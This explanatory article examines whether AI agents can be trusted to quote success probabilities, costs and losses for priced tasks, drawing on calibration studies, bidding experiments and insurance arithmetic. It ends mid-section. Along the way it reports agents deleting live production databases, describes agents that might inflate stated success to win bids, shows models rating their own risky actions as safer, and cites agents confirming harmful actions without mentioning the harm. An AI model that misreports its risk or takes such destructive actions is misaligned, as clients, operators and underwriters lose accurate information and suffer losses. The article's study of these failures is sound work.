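# Can AI agents be trusted to estimate and price the risk of their own tasks?

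## What does it mean for an agent to price its own risk?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on its own using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. Companies offer agents by subscription, by usage or for a fee per task. When the fee is per task, someone has to decide beforehand how to price the risk that the job goes wrong. Other industries have long faced the same problem. Building contractors post performance bonds, doctors carry malpractice insurance, and online marketplaces hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Similar arrangements for agents are new, and some of them start from figures that the agent itself supplies.

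An agent's quote is the price, success probability or expected loss that it states before a task. Whether to rely on a quote depends on whether the agent knows its risk and, separately, on whether it reports what it knows. An agent knows its risk to the extent that the information it has and can use supports an accurate estimate. This use of "knows" implies nothing about an inner life.

### A job from request to payment

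Suppose a small boat rental firm wants to store a mobile number for each customer. This means adding a field to a table in its live database, which its website reads and writes all day. Programmers call such a change to a table's structure a schema migration. It is routine work, and the firm asks a coding agent to do it.

The client, here the boat firm, wants the task done and pays for it. The operator is the company that deploys the agent and keeps its earnings. An underwriter may cover the cost of a failure in return for a premium, and a person, an arbitrator or a set of automatic tests must judge the result. The agent keeps none of the money, so payment affects its quotes indirectly, through the operator's instructions, the choice of model, or the model's training.

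The client asks the agent to add the field by midnight without losing any data. The agent inspects the code and the database without changing either, then quotes $1.75 with an 80% chance of success. The client and operator sign an agreement that fixes the fee, the deadline and the test for success. The client pays the fee into escrow, where a third party holds it until the result is known. If the client also wants cover for its data, the underwriter assesses the job, sets a premium, and may ask the operator for collateral, an asset the operator forfeits after a covered failure. The agent gets permission to write to the database only after these steps. Afterward, the evaluator checks the outcome against the agreement, and the escrow holder releases or refunds the fee. If insured data are lost, the client files a claim and the underwriter pays up to the policy's limit, using the collateral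 to offset part of the payment. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same sequence as a common settlement procedure, the Agentic Risk Standard.

These parties want different things from the quote. The operator usually gains from a low stated risk, which wins the job from rivals and reduces the collateral. When there are no rivals, a high stated risk justifies a higher price and gives the operator an excuse if the task fails. The client wants an accurate figure for its own decision but would be happy for the underwriter to see a low one. The underwriter can earn more on a high figure, unless the price drives the client away. A figure that is too low is worse for the underwriter. Hua and colleagues point out that an underwriter that underestimates risk ends up insolvent, while one that overestimates it burdens good providers with needless collateral.

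### What the agent has to estimate

To quote a price for the boat firm's job, the agent needs the chance of failure, the size of the loss and the cost of the attempt. Each depends on different information, and the agent doesn't have all of it.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the chance of success as the probability that an agent built on a given model completes a given task, conditional on what the estimator can see at the time. Before the work, the estimator can see the task description and has read-only access to the code. Afterwards, it can also see the finished change. In the paper's opening example, a repair to a login service, the estimated chance of success rose from 72% before any code was written to 78% midway and 92% on review, but the repair failed.

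The chance also depends on the model's tools and permissions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a coding agent repairing the structure of a developer's live database on July 28, 2026 ran a command that dropped all 22 tables. The tool it used needs a disposable practice database, but the agent had supplied the address of the live one. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool wipes the practice database at the start of every run, without asking. Madden, who works for the tool's maker and was presenting a new version, calls such disasters failures of tools rather than of agents. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but an agent that prices only its skill at writing migrations will leave out the risk that a tool wipes the live database.

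Loss is even harder to estimate. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent on a routine task hit a credential problem and deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The founder, Jeremy Crane, counted three months of lost reservations and 30 hours of disruption. The hosting company then contacted Crane and, within half an hour, restored everything from off-site backups that had looked unavailable to the user. The same deletion could have permanently destroyed the business's records or disrupted it for a weekend, and the agent could not have determined which from its task description.

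Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, build their pricing method around this dependence. The same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a live software migration and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow, so they tie the loss to a particular customer, task and record of actions. Because irreversibility multiplies every other factor in their score, an agent that only reads data cannot generate a claim. In the boat firm's case, the client knows best what a day offline costs, so an agent that quotes an expected loss without asking is guessing. Past averages are also a limited guide because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes, losses in this field are heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

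The cost of the attempt is harder to estimate than it looks. It is mostly the price of tokens, the small chunks of text by which model providers bill, plus any computing time. But an agent doesn't know in advance how many dead ends it will explore. A bigger budget can also raise the chance of success, so giving a single figure for cost and another for probability is a simplification.

### From estimates to a price

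The simplest contract pays the operator only on success and charges a penalty on failure. Let b be the fee and p the probability of success. The operator spends the cost of the attempt either way, collects b with probability p, and pays the penalty with probability 1 − p. Its expected profit is

p × b − cost − penalty × (1 − p).

Setting this to zero and solving for b gives the break-even bid, the lowest price at which the agent expects not to lose money for its operator:

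b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses this formula to turn models' stated probabilities into bids. With a cost of $1, a penalty of $2 and p = 0.8, the numerator is $1 + $0.40, and dividing by 0.8 gives a bid of $1.75. If eight of ten such jobs succeed, the agent breaks even, because the $14 it earns covers $10 in costs and $4 in penalties. The formula divides by p because the successful jobs have to cover the cost of the failed ones. The bid would be $1.25 without the penalty, or $4 with the penalty and p = 0.5.

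The $2 penalty is a term of the contract and has no necessary relation to what the client loses. Xu and colleagues observe that providers often disclaim consequential damages, the losses that follow from a failure beyond the fee itself. Somebody still bears them, and insurance is one way to settle who. The actuarially fair premium is the probability of a covered failure times the loss it causes. On top of it the underwriter adds a loading, a margin for administration, profit and the capital it must hold against bad years:

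premium = probability of covered failure × loss × (1 + loading).

The probability here usually differs from the 1 − p of the bid, because most of the 20% of attempts that fail on the boat firm's job will fail harmlessly, with a missing field and a refund. If one failure in forty, or 0.5% of all attempts, destroys data and causes $5,000 of damage, the fair premium is $25. A 20% loading raises it to $30, on a job priced at $1.75, so the client might sensibly spend the money on testing its backups instead. The cost remains even when nobody buys cover, since an operator that had to make good the data itself, on top of the ordinary penalty, would see its break-even bid rise to $33. The premium also depends on a probability that a few dozen past jobs can't establish precisely, since fifty clean migrations are consistent with a risk of either 0.1% or 1%.

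The calculation is more complicated for real policies. The client pays the first part of a loss, up to the deductible, and a limit caps the payout. Xu and colleagues also add a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the boat firm, that average is $500, twenty times the overall average of $25. An underwriter that ignored it would hold too little capital.

### How to tell a good estimate from a bad one

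The outcome of a single task can't show whether an agent's 80% estimate of success was right. Over many tasks, its estimates can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so tasks rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to rank jobs by risk, and vice versa. Suppose seven of ten jobs succeed. An agent called Flat gives each job a 70% chance of success. Flat is perfectly calibrated, but the client can't tell from its estimates which three jobs to hand to a human. Another agent, Sorter, gives each job that succeeds a 95% chance and each job that fails an 85% chance. It ranks the jobs perfectly but is overconfident, because its estimates imply about nine successes.

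| Agent | Stated probability | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all ten jobs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Sorter | 95% on the successes, 85% on the failures | 0.29 | 1 | 0.22 |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies all three of these measures to agents. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts with similar stated probabilities, takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Sorter is 5 points off on seven jobs and 85 points off on three, so its ECE is 0.29. AUROC measures discrimination. If every success is paired with every failure, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the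 stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0; lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, which is why Flat and Sorter get almost equal scores despite having opposite faults.

For pricing, Sorter's fault is much easier to repair than Flat's. Anyone with Sorter's track record can learn to read 95% as "yes" and 85% as "no", but Flat's forecasts contain no such distinction to work with. Real agents can have both faults. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Codex review finished code changes, a standard statistical rescaling cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But because the rescaling preserves the order of the forecasts, it left discrimination at 0.58, not far above chance.

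Adverse selection is the tendency of the worst risks to buy the most cover when the underwriter cannot tell risks apart. If every operator is charged $30, those with careful agents drop out, those with careless agents stay, and $30 is soon too little to cover the losses. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, as when an insured operator stops paying for a trial run on a copy of the database. Limited liability is a cap on what a party can be made to pay, usually the assets or collateral it has put up. An operator with only $1,000 treats a $5,000 loss and a $50,000 loss alike. These problems can arise wherever agents are insured, and the buyers are varied. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent developers, the businesses that deploy agents and the providers of the underlying models all need cover, both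 for their own losses and for harm to others.

### Ignorance and misreporting

Suppose the agent tells the boat firm it has a 90% chance of success, when the true chance is 80%, and bids $1.33, the break-even price at 90%. The client sees the same quote regardless of how the agent arrived at it.

If the agent overestimates its chance of success, its operator loses an average of 33 cents per job and would want to know about the error as much as the client would. The remedy is better information, such as a record of past results, a statistical correction, or training on forecasts. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave models a short summary of their own past success rates and their usual over- or underconfidence, average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. A heavier penalty does little to improve the agent's forecasts. If the penalty rises from $2 to $10, an agent that still believes its chance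 of success is 90% bids $2.22, and its operator's average loss grows to $1.22 per job, which may eventually drive the operator out of business.

An agent may also misreport its chance of success, stating 90% when its information supports 80%, because the higher figure is more profitable. This can be profitable if the operator expects to escape the penalty, say because it has no assets to seize. The agent's real break-even price is then $1.25, and a bid of $1.33 earns about 7 cents per job while undercutting every honest rival that intends to pay its penalties. A card of past results doesn't help, since the agent already had the right number. It helps to change the payoff, either with collateral that makes the penalty enforceable or with a proper scoring rule (a reward for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states its true belief), or to check the claim independently.

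Neither a single quote nor a long record of optimistic ones is enough to tell which of these is happening. A more telling test is to hold the job fixed and vary what the operator stands to gain. If the estimate changes with the payoff by more than it varies between identical runs, it depends on something other than the database. This test can miss cases where an operator has selected or trained its agents on jobs won, regardless of jobs completed, until they are optimistic at any payoff and have no better estimate to withhold. The operator then has the same motive as in a misreport, but the agent has become ignorant, so rewarding it for stating its true belief would only produce the same inflated number.

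## How accurately do agents predict their own success?

Researchers test how well an agent predicts its own success by asking it for a success probability on each of many tasks, letting it attempt them all, and comparing the forecasts with the results. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues did this with three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. Separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. One group of copies saw only the task and the untouched code. A second group saw the finished change and judged whether it was correct, and a third did the same but was told to look for bugs first. All the estimators could read files but not run the tests.

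| Model and actual success rate | When and how asked | Average stated success | AUROC (95% interval, where published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After the work | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After, hunting for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 |
| | After the work | 77% | 0.51 |
| | After, hunting for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
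| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After, hunting for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every average forecast is too high, by between 20 and 77 points. Most errors on single tasks are also overestimates. For repairs that failed, 62% of forecasts had put the chance of success at 70% or more, while for repairs that succeeded, only 11% had put it below 30%. An agent like Flat that always quoted its model's true success rate would have done better, with a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The real agents' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

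The AUROC figures are harder to interpret, because 100 tasks with 22 to 35 successes are too few for a precise estimate. A value of 0.62 with an interval from 0.50 to 0.75 is compatible with anything from no ability to sort tasks to a fairly useful one. All three models sorted tasks slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterward, even though they had less information beforehand. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and if the earlier and later estimates were equally good, all three models would still do better beforehand about one time in eight by chance.

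A client could not have solved this problem by asking several models. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether a repair would pass (counting estimates above 50% as a yes) in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The same optimism appears on much smaller jobs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, they showed each model 1,140 short Python problems and asked how likely it was to solve each in a single attempt, warning that a later failure would have serious consequences. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning,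 because a model that can think before answering might solve the problem first and then report the result as a prediction. The experiment therefore measures first impressions, and a working agent with time to think might predict more accurately.

### Asking for bugs

The bug-hunting instruction makes the reviewer look for ways a repair might fail instead of confirming that it works. In one repair that failed, to the online book catalogue OpenLibrary, the ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible-looking addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the new field to the code that assembles the output, noticed that this code would still leave the field out, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

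Across all tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work also reduced calibration error, but by less, to 0.32 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.31 for Claude.

But when most attempts fail, anything that lowers the forecasts will bring them closer to the truth. A reviewer that subtracted 12 points from every estimate would look better calibrated without being any better at telling which repairs work. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the bug-hunting instruction lowered each estimate, then averaged the drops separately for repairs that worked and repairs that failed. A larger average drop for the failed repairs means the instruction helped the reviewer tell the two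 groups apart, while equal drops mean it only made the estimates lower overall.

Asking GPT-5.2 Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates about equally on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points). An operator could get the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from the ordinary estimates, and statistically rescaling the ordinary reviews did much better. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which suggests that these models were detecting real failures, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Together, the results suggest that asking for bugs reliably makes agents less optimistic and may also make some models better at telling failure from success.

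### Estimates during the work

If estimates improved as a job went on, an operator could stop a failing attempt before paying for the rest of it. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, a pattern they call "cold feet". The drop did little to distinguish failures from successes, because average confidence for the two groups stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that result rests on 22 successful repairs.

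Claude's estimates also depended heavily on how it was asked. Three quarters of the way through the work, it gave its repairs an average 17% chance of success, but when it was shown the finished changes, it gave them 61%. The true rate was 27% in both cases. The prompt used during the work mentioned signs of confusion, while the later one presented a complete change and asked whether it was correct.

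Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their third experiment, ten model configurations attempted 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Pro but easier, and estimated their chance of success after each command. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models first got better at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, but it later rose on the others too and closed the gap. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than those without it.

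The two experiments used different models and tasks, but it may matter more that Barkan's agents rated their own work in the conversation where they were doing it, while Kaddour's estimators were fresh copies reading a log. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had ten models rate an action presented either as the model's own earlier turn in a conversation or as material supplied by a user. The models tended to rate the same action as more correct and less risky when it appeared in their own turn. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect by itself. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code containing a planted security flaw. An operator who wants a progress report would therefore do better to ask for it in a new conversation than to ask the agent doing the work.

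In some settings, agents can judge their finished work well. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on long web research questions. The average AUROC of the agents' stated confidence rose from about 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at the end. Early confidence seems less informative because agents on such tasks keep abandoning one line of search for another, so it refers to a path they later drop. For one question, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when it opened the right biography. Confidence at the halfway point was more informative on command-line coding tasks, where each change persists and constrains the next, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78.

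When judging finished work, Li's agents had an AUROC of 0.85, while Kaddour's reviewers scored barely more than 0.5. One likely reason is that Li's agents had seen evidence of success or failure as they worked, such as a page that matched every clue or a command that returned an error, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read code. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) fits this explanation. On AppWorld, a set of simulated app tasks in which failed runs show no obvious sign of failure, agents' stated confidence scored 0.72 as a predictor of success, while a lookup of how similar past tasks had turned out scored 0.86. On two other benchmarks, where the record of the run shows the failure, asking the agent worked about as well as any method could.

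None of this helps much with a quote, which the agent must give before any such evidence exists.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

An agent's forecast may differ from the belief it acts on if the forecast has no consequences. Barkan and colleagues therefore added financial stakes in their second experiment. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. It could see the full history when considering each new offer.

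The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, using all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit. Each contract therefore had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and earn 50 cents per contract offered.

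GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior over the nine contracts and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Yet none of them had become much better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50%.

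A model that accepts nearly every contract can increase its profit by being more selective, even if it gets no better at judging which ones it can complete. Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 contracts, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. If it accepts 96, turning away four that it would have failed, it wins 50 and loses 46, for a profit of $4. If it ranks the contracts exactly as before but accepts only its top 50, it might win 33 and lose 17, for a profit of $16. This is useful to clients and operators because a cut-off is much easier to change than a model's ability to predict its own success.

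Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions made sense given the stated chances. An agent that cared only about average profit would accept any contract above 50%. The models applied a cut-off quite consistently, but a higher one, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. They worked out how much by using the fact that at the cut-off a rational agent doesn't mind whether it accepts. If p is the cut-off, w the money earned so far and u(w) the value the agent places on having it, then

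p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

For example, a model with no winnings and a cut-off of 70% must weigh a lost dollar 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as a gained one. The values obtained this way rose steadily with wealth for every model, as they should for a rational agent. So the models made roughly reasonable choices given their estimates, but lost money they could have kept because those estimates were too high.

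The losses suggest that high forecasts come from ignorance rather than misreporting, because a model that privately knew its true chances would have declined the bad contracts. There are two reasons for caution. First, models had to state the probability right before the decision, and a model may choose a decision that matches the number it has just written. Second, Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances sharply while lowering its stated chances only a little. Risk aversion would explain this, but so would stated chances that didn't fully reflect what the model had learned. Barkan and colleagues inferred the risk aversion from the stated numbers, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

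### Do newer models do better?

In the first experiment, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and showed signs of sorting tasks better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The results from the second half of 2026 are just as mixed.

In October, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting, from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. GLM-5.2's error was also smaller than any of the three models made on SWE-bench Pro in February, but it succeeded on 62% to 73% of single attempts, which left less room for overconfidence. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted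 an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then guess their score out of 100 on hidden tests. Each guess is an estimate of the quality of finished work, not a probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 was the exception and usually guessed more than 10 points too low.

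Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored around 65 and 61, and Opus 5 around 97, so all three must have rated themselves somewhere in the 80s. An agent that habitually answers "about 85" will overestimate mediocre work and underestimate excellent work, so Opus 5's low estimate doesn't necessarily mean it has become more cautious. On one very hard program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed around 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

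In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder task (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, and it settled nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. Settling nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the forecasts implied about 54. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by answering 50% every time.

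The model's estimates were better at ranking the problems than at predicting its actual chance of success. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain, and a standard approximation puts the true value anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9.

The way the model chose its problems probably accounts for part of the gap. Anyone who picks the jobs that look most promising will pick many whose chances they overestimated, even if their estimates are right on average across all jobs. Economists call the equivalent in auctions the winner's curse. Because of this selection effect, the study is a poor guide to the model's forecasts on assigned work, but a rather good one to marketplaces where agents choose what to bid on.

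Newer models are not clearly better at predicting their own success. The average gap between predicted and actual success is smaller where models now succeed often, but it hasn't shrunk where they don't. Results are similar outside agent work. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of confidence in answering questions, found that larger models within a generation were better calibrated, but that the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst of those tested. The studies include forecasts of running time, but not of success, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the newest models they cover.

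### Why are the estimates too high?

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change anchors the reviewer, who sees plausible code and stops thinking about what makes the task hard. In their example, a repair to a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began. It also identified the main risk, that it would need the exact name of an internal setting it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy-looking change, it estimated 82%, but the change failed. However, the averages don't support anchoring as a general explanation for overconfidence. Seeing the finished change raised GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate by only 3 points, and lowered Claude's by 3 and Gemini's by 22. Anchoring may explain why reviewers are poor at telling good repairs from bad ones, but not why forecasts are already far too high before there is any change to look at.

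The evidence that agents favor their own work is similarly unclear. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2 Codex's changes 19 points higher than its own. GPT-5.2 Codex did succeed more often, so both models may have been recognizing better work. Both were overconfident about all the changes they rated, including their own.

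*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent which has committed to an action tends to justify it. This proposal has stronger evidence than the others, because the experiments of Khullar and colleagues changed only where the action appeared in the conversation. The inflation was also larger for wrong code than for right code, which is the worst case for anyone relying on a self-review. But this mechanism, too, can only apply once the agent has committed to an action.

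Two explanations remain for errors in forecasts made before the work. One is that agents lack information about the job, which the client can supply. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied what they told agents about four scientific tasks, from the task alone to a full recipe, and found that fuller information improved both the results and the calibration. The other explanation is that agents habitually give high numbers regardless of the task. Gemini's average of 99% before the work and the self-scores in the 80s both look like examples of this habit, which is easy to correct with a track record as long as the jobs stay similar.

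### Forecasts of cost, time and damage

A price also depends on the cost of the attempt, which agents tend to underestimate. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then replayed them turn by turn and asked how much more the agent would need to spend. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task type. Success at the tasks was only weakly related to accuracy in estimating their cost. Opus 4.7 completed the most SWE-bench repairs, but the true figure fell inside its range only 30% of the time.

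The models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that would fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Still, stopping whenever a model labeled a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 points.

Agents err in the other direction when they estimate time, usually predicting that a task will take longer than it does. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long, as were 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. An agent can overestimate the minutes and underestimate the tokens for the same job, so an operator that pays by the token can't assume that a generous time estimate means the token estimate is high enough.

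No published study appears to have asked agents to estimate the loss from a failure and compared their estimates with actual losses. The closest work concerns ratings of risk. In a simulated leak of confidential email, Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it was presented as someone else's action, and 0 when it was presented as its own. *SEAM* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer through its screens could identify a harm when asked about it, but confirmed the action anyway. In 98.8% of the harmful runs without written reasoning, the agents never mentioned the fact that made the action harmful. Such an agent may have the information an underwriter needs and still leave it out of a quote unless someone asks about the particular harm. Even then, its answer would only indicate whether the action is dangerous, without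 the dollar amount needed to set a premium.

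## What do wrong estimates do to bids and premiums?

If the agent quoting for the boat firm's job believes its chance of success is 95% when it is really 80%, it bids $1.16 instead of $1.75. It still succeeds on only eight jobs in ten, so the fee brings in an average of 93 cents against $1.40 in costs and penalties, and its operator loses 47 cents per job. If q is the probability the agent believes and p is the true one, the break-even formula implies that a bidder who receives its own bid can expect

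loss per job = (cost + penalty) × (1 − p/q).

If an agent is underconfident, q is smaller than p and it makes a profit instead of a loss on the jobs it wins. An agent that believes its chance is 60% bids $3 and would make $1 per job. But it would win few jobs, because an equally able rival with an accurate estimate can bid $1.75. The operator's lost work is harder to notice than the money lost through overconfidence, because a rejected bid doesn't show up as a loss in the accounts.

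The operator directly bears the agent's errors about cost. For example, an agent might correctly estimate its chance of success at 80% but expect to spend 20 cents on tokens when the true figure is a dollar. It then bids 75 cents and loses 80 cents per job, the same amount by which it underestimated the cost.

### The most optimistic bidder wins

Competition can produce losses even when agents are right on average. Suppose five agents bid for the boat firm's job. Each has a true 80% chance of success, but they estimate it at 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. Their bids range from $2.29 for the agent that estimates 70% to $1.33 for the one that estimates 90%. The estimates average 80%, but the client takes the lowest bid, which comes from the agent that most overestimates its chance of success. That agent's operator loses an average of 33 cents on the job.

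Thaler (1988) traces the idea of the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who argued that in a sale of drilling rights "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". *On Competitive Bidding* put the claim into a mathematical model and found that it holds much more generally. Thaler suggests a classroom version in which students bid for a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

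More rivals make the winner's curse worse. If the agents' estimates are normally distributed around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the winner loses about 9 cents per job against one rival, 20 cents against four and 26 cents against nine. A careful bidder would raise its price to allow for this, but it would have to know how noisy its own estimates are, which is harder than making the estimate.

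The winner's curse is also larger when the bidders are about equally good, because a low bid then mostly reflects error. If one agent is much better than the others, a low bid partly reflects ability.

### Six models bid for software repairs

In April 2026, Fradkin and Krishnan tested what bids real models would make. Their benchmark, MarketBench, used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to about a dozen mature Python projects. Before each attempt, a model received the problem and the commands that would test the repair, then estimated its chance of solving the task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use.

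| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | 30.3¢ | 39.1¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | 8.0¢ | 26.0¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | 6.4¢ | 28.8¢ |
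| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | 0.7¢ | 22.7¢ |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | 0.6¢ | 38.5¢ |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | 5.0¢ | 37.5¢ |

The models' success rates differ by about 5 points, but their average forecasts differ by more than 31 points, so most of the difference between their forecasts is error. This is the worst case for the winner's curse. Only the two Claude models had better Brier scores than a forecaster that, like Flat, always quotes the model's own success rate, and their scores were just 6% and 2% better.

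All six models also underestimated their token use. In a blog post on the study, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Krishnan and Fradkin report that the median forecast was a fifth of actual use, and Gemini's was a fiftieth.

The direction of the error in stated success can change from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.5 overestimated its success by 37 points on the harder repairs in SWE-bench Pro, but underestimated it by 4 points here. Its success rate was more than 50 points higher here, while its average forecast was only about 12 points higher. An operator who lowered Opus's estimates on this test because of its SWE-bench Pro results would have made its bids much too high.

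### Why the overconfident model won

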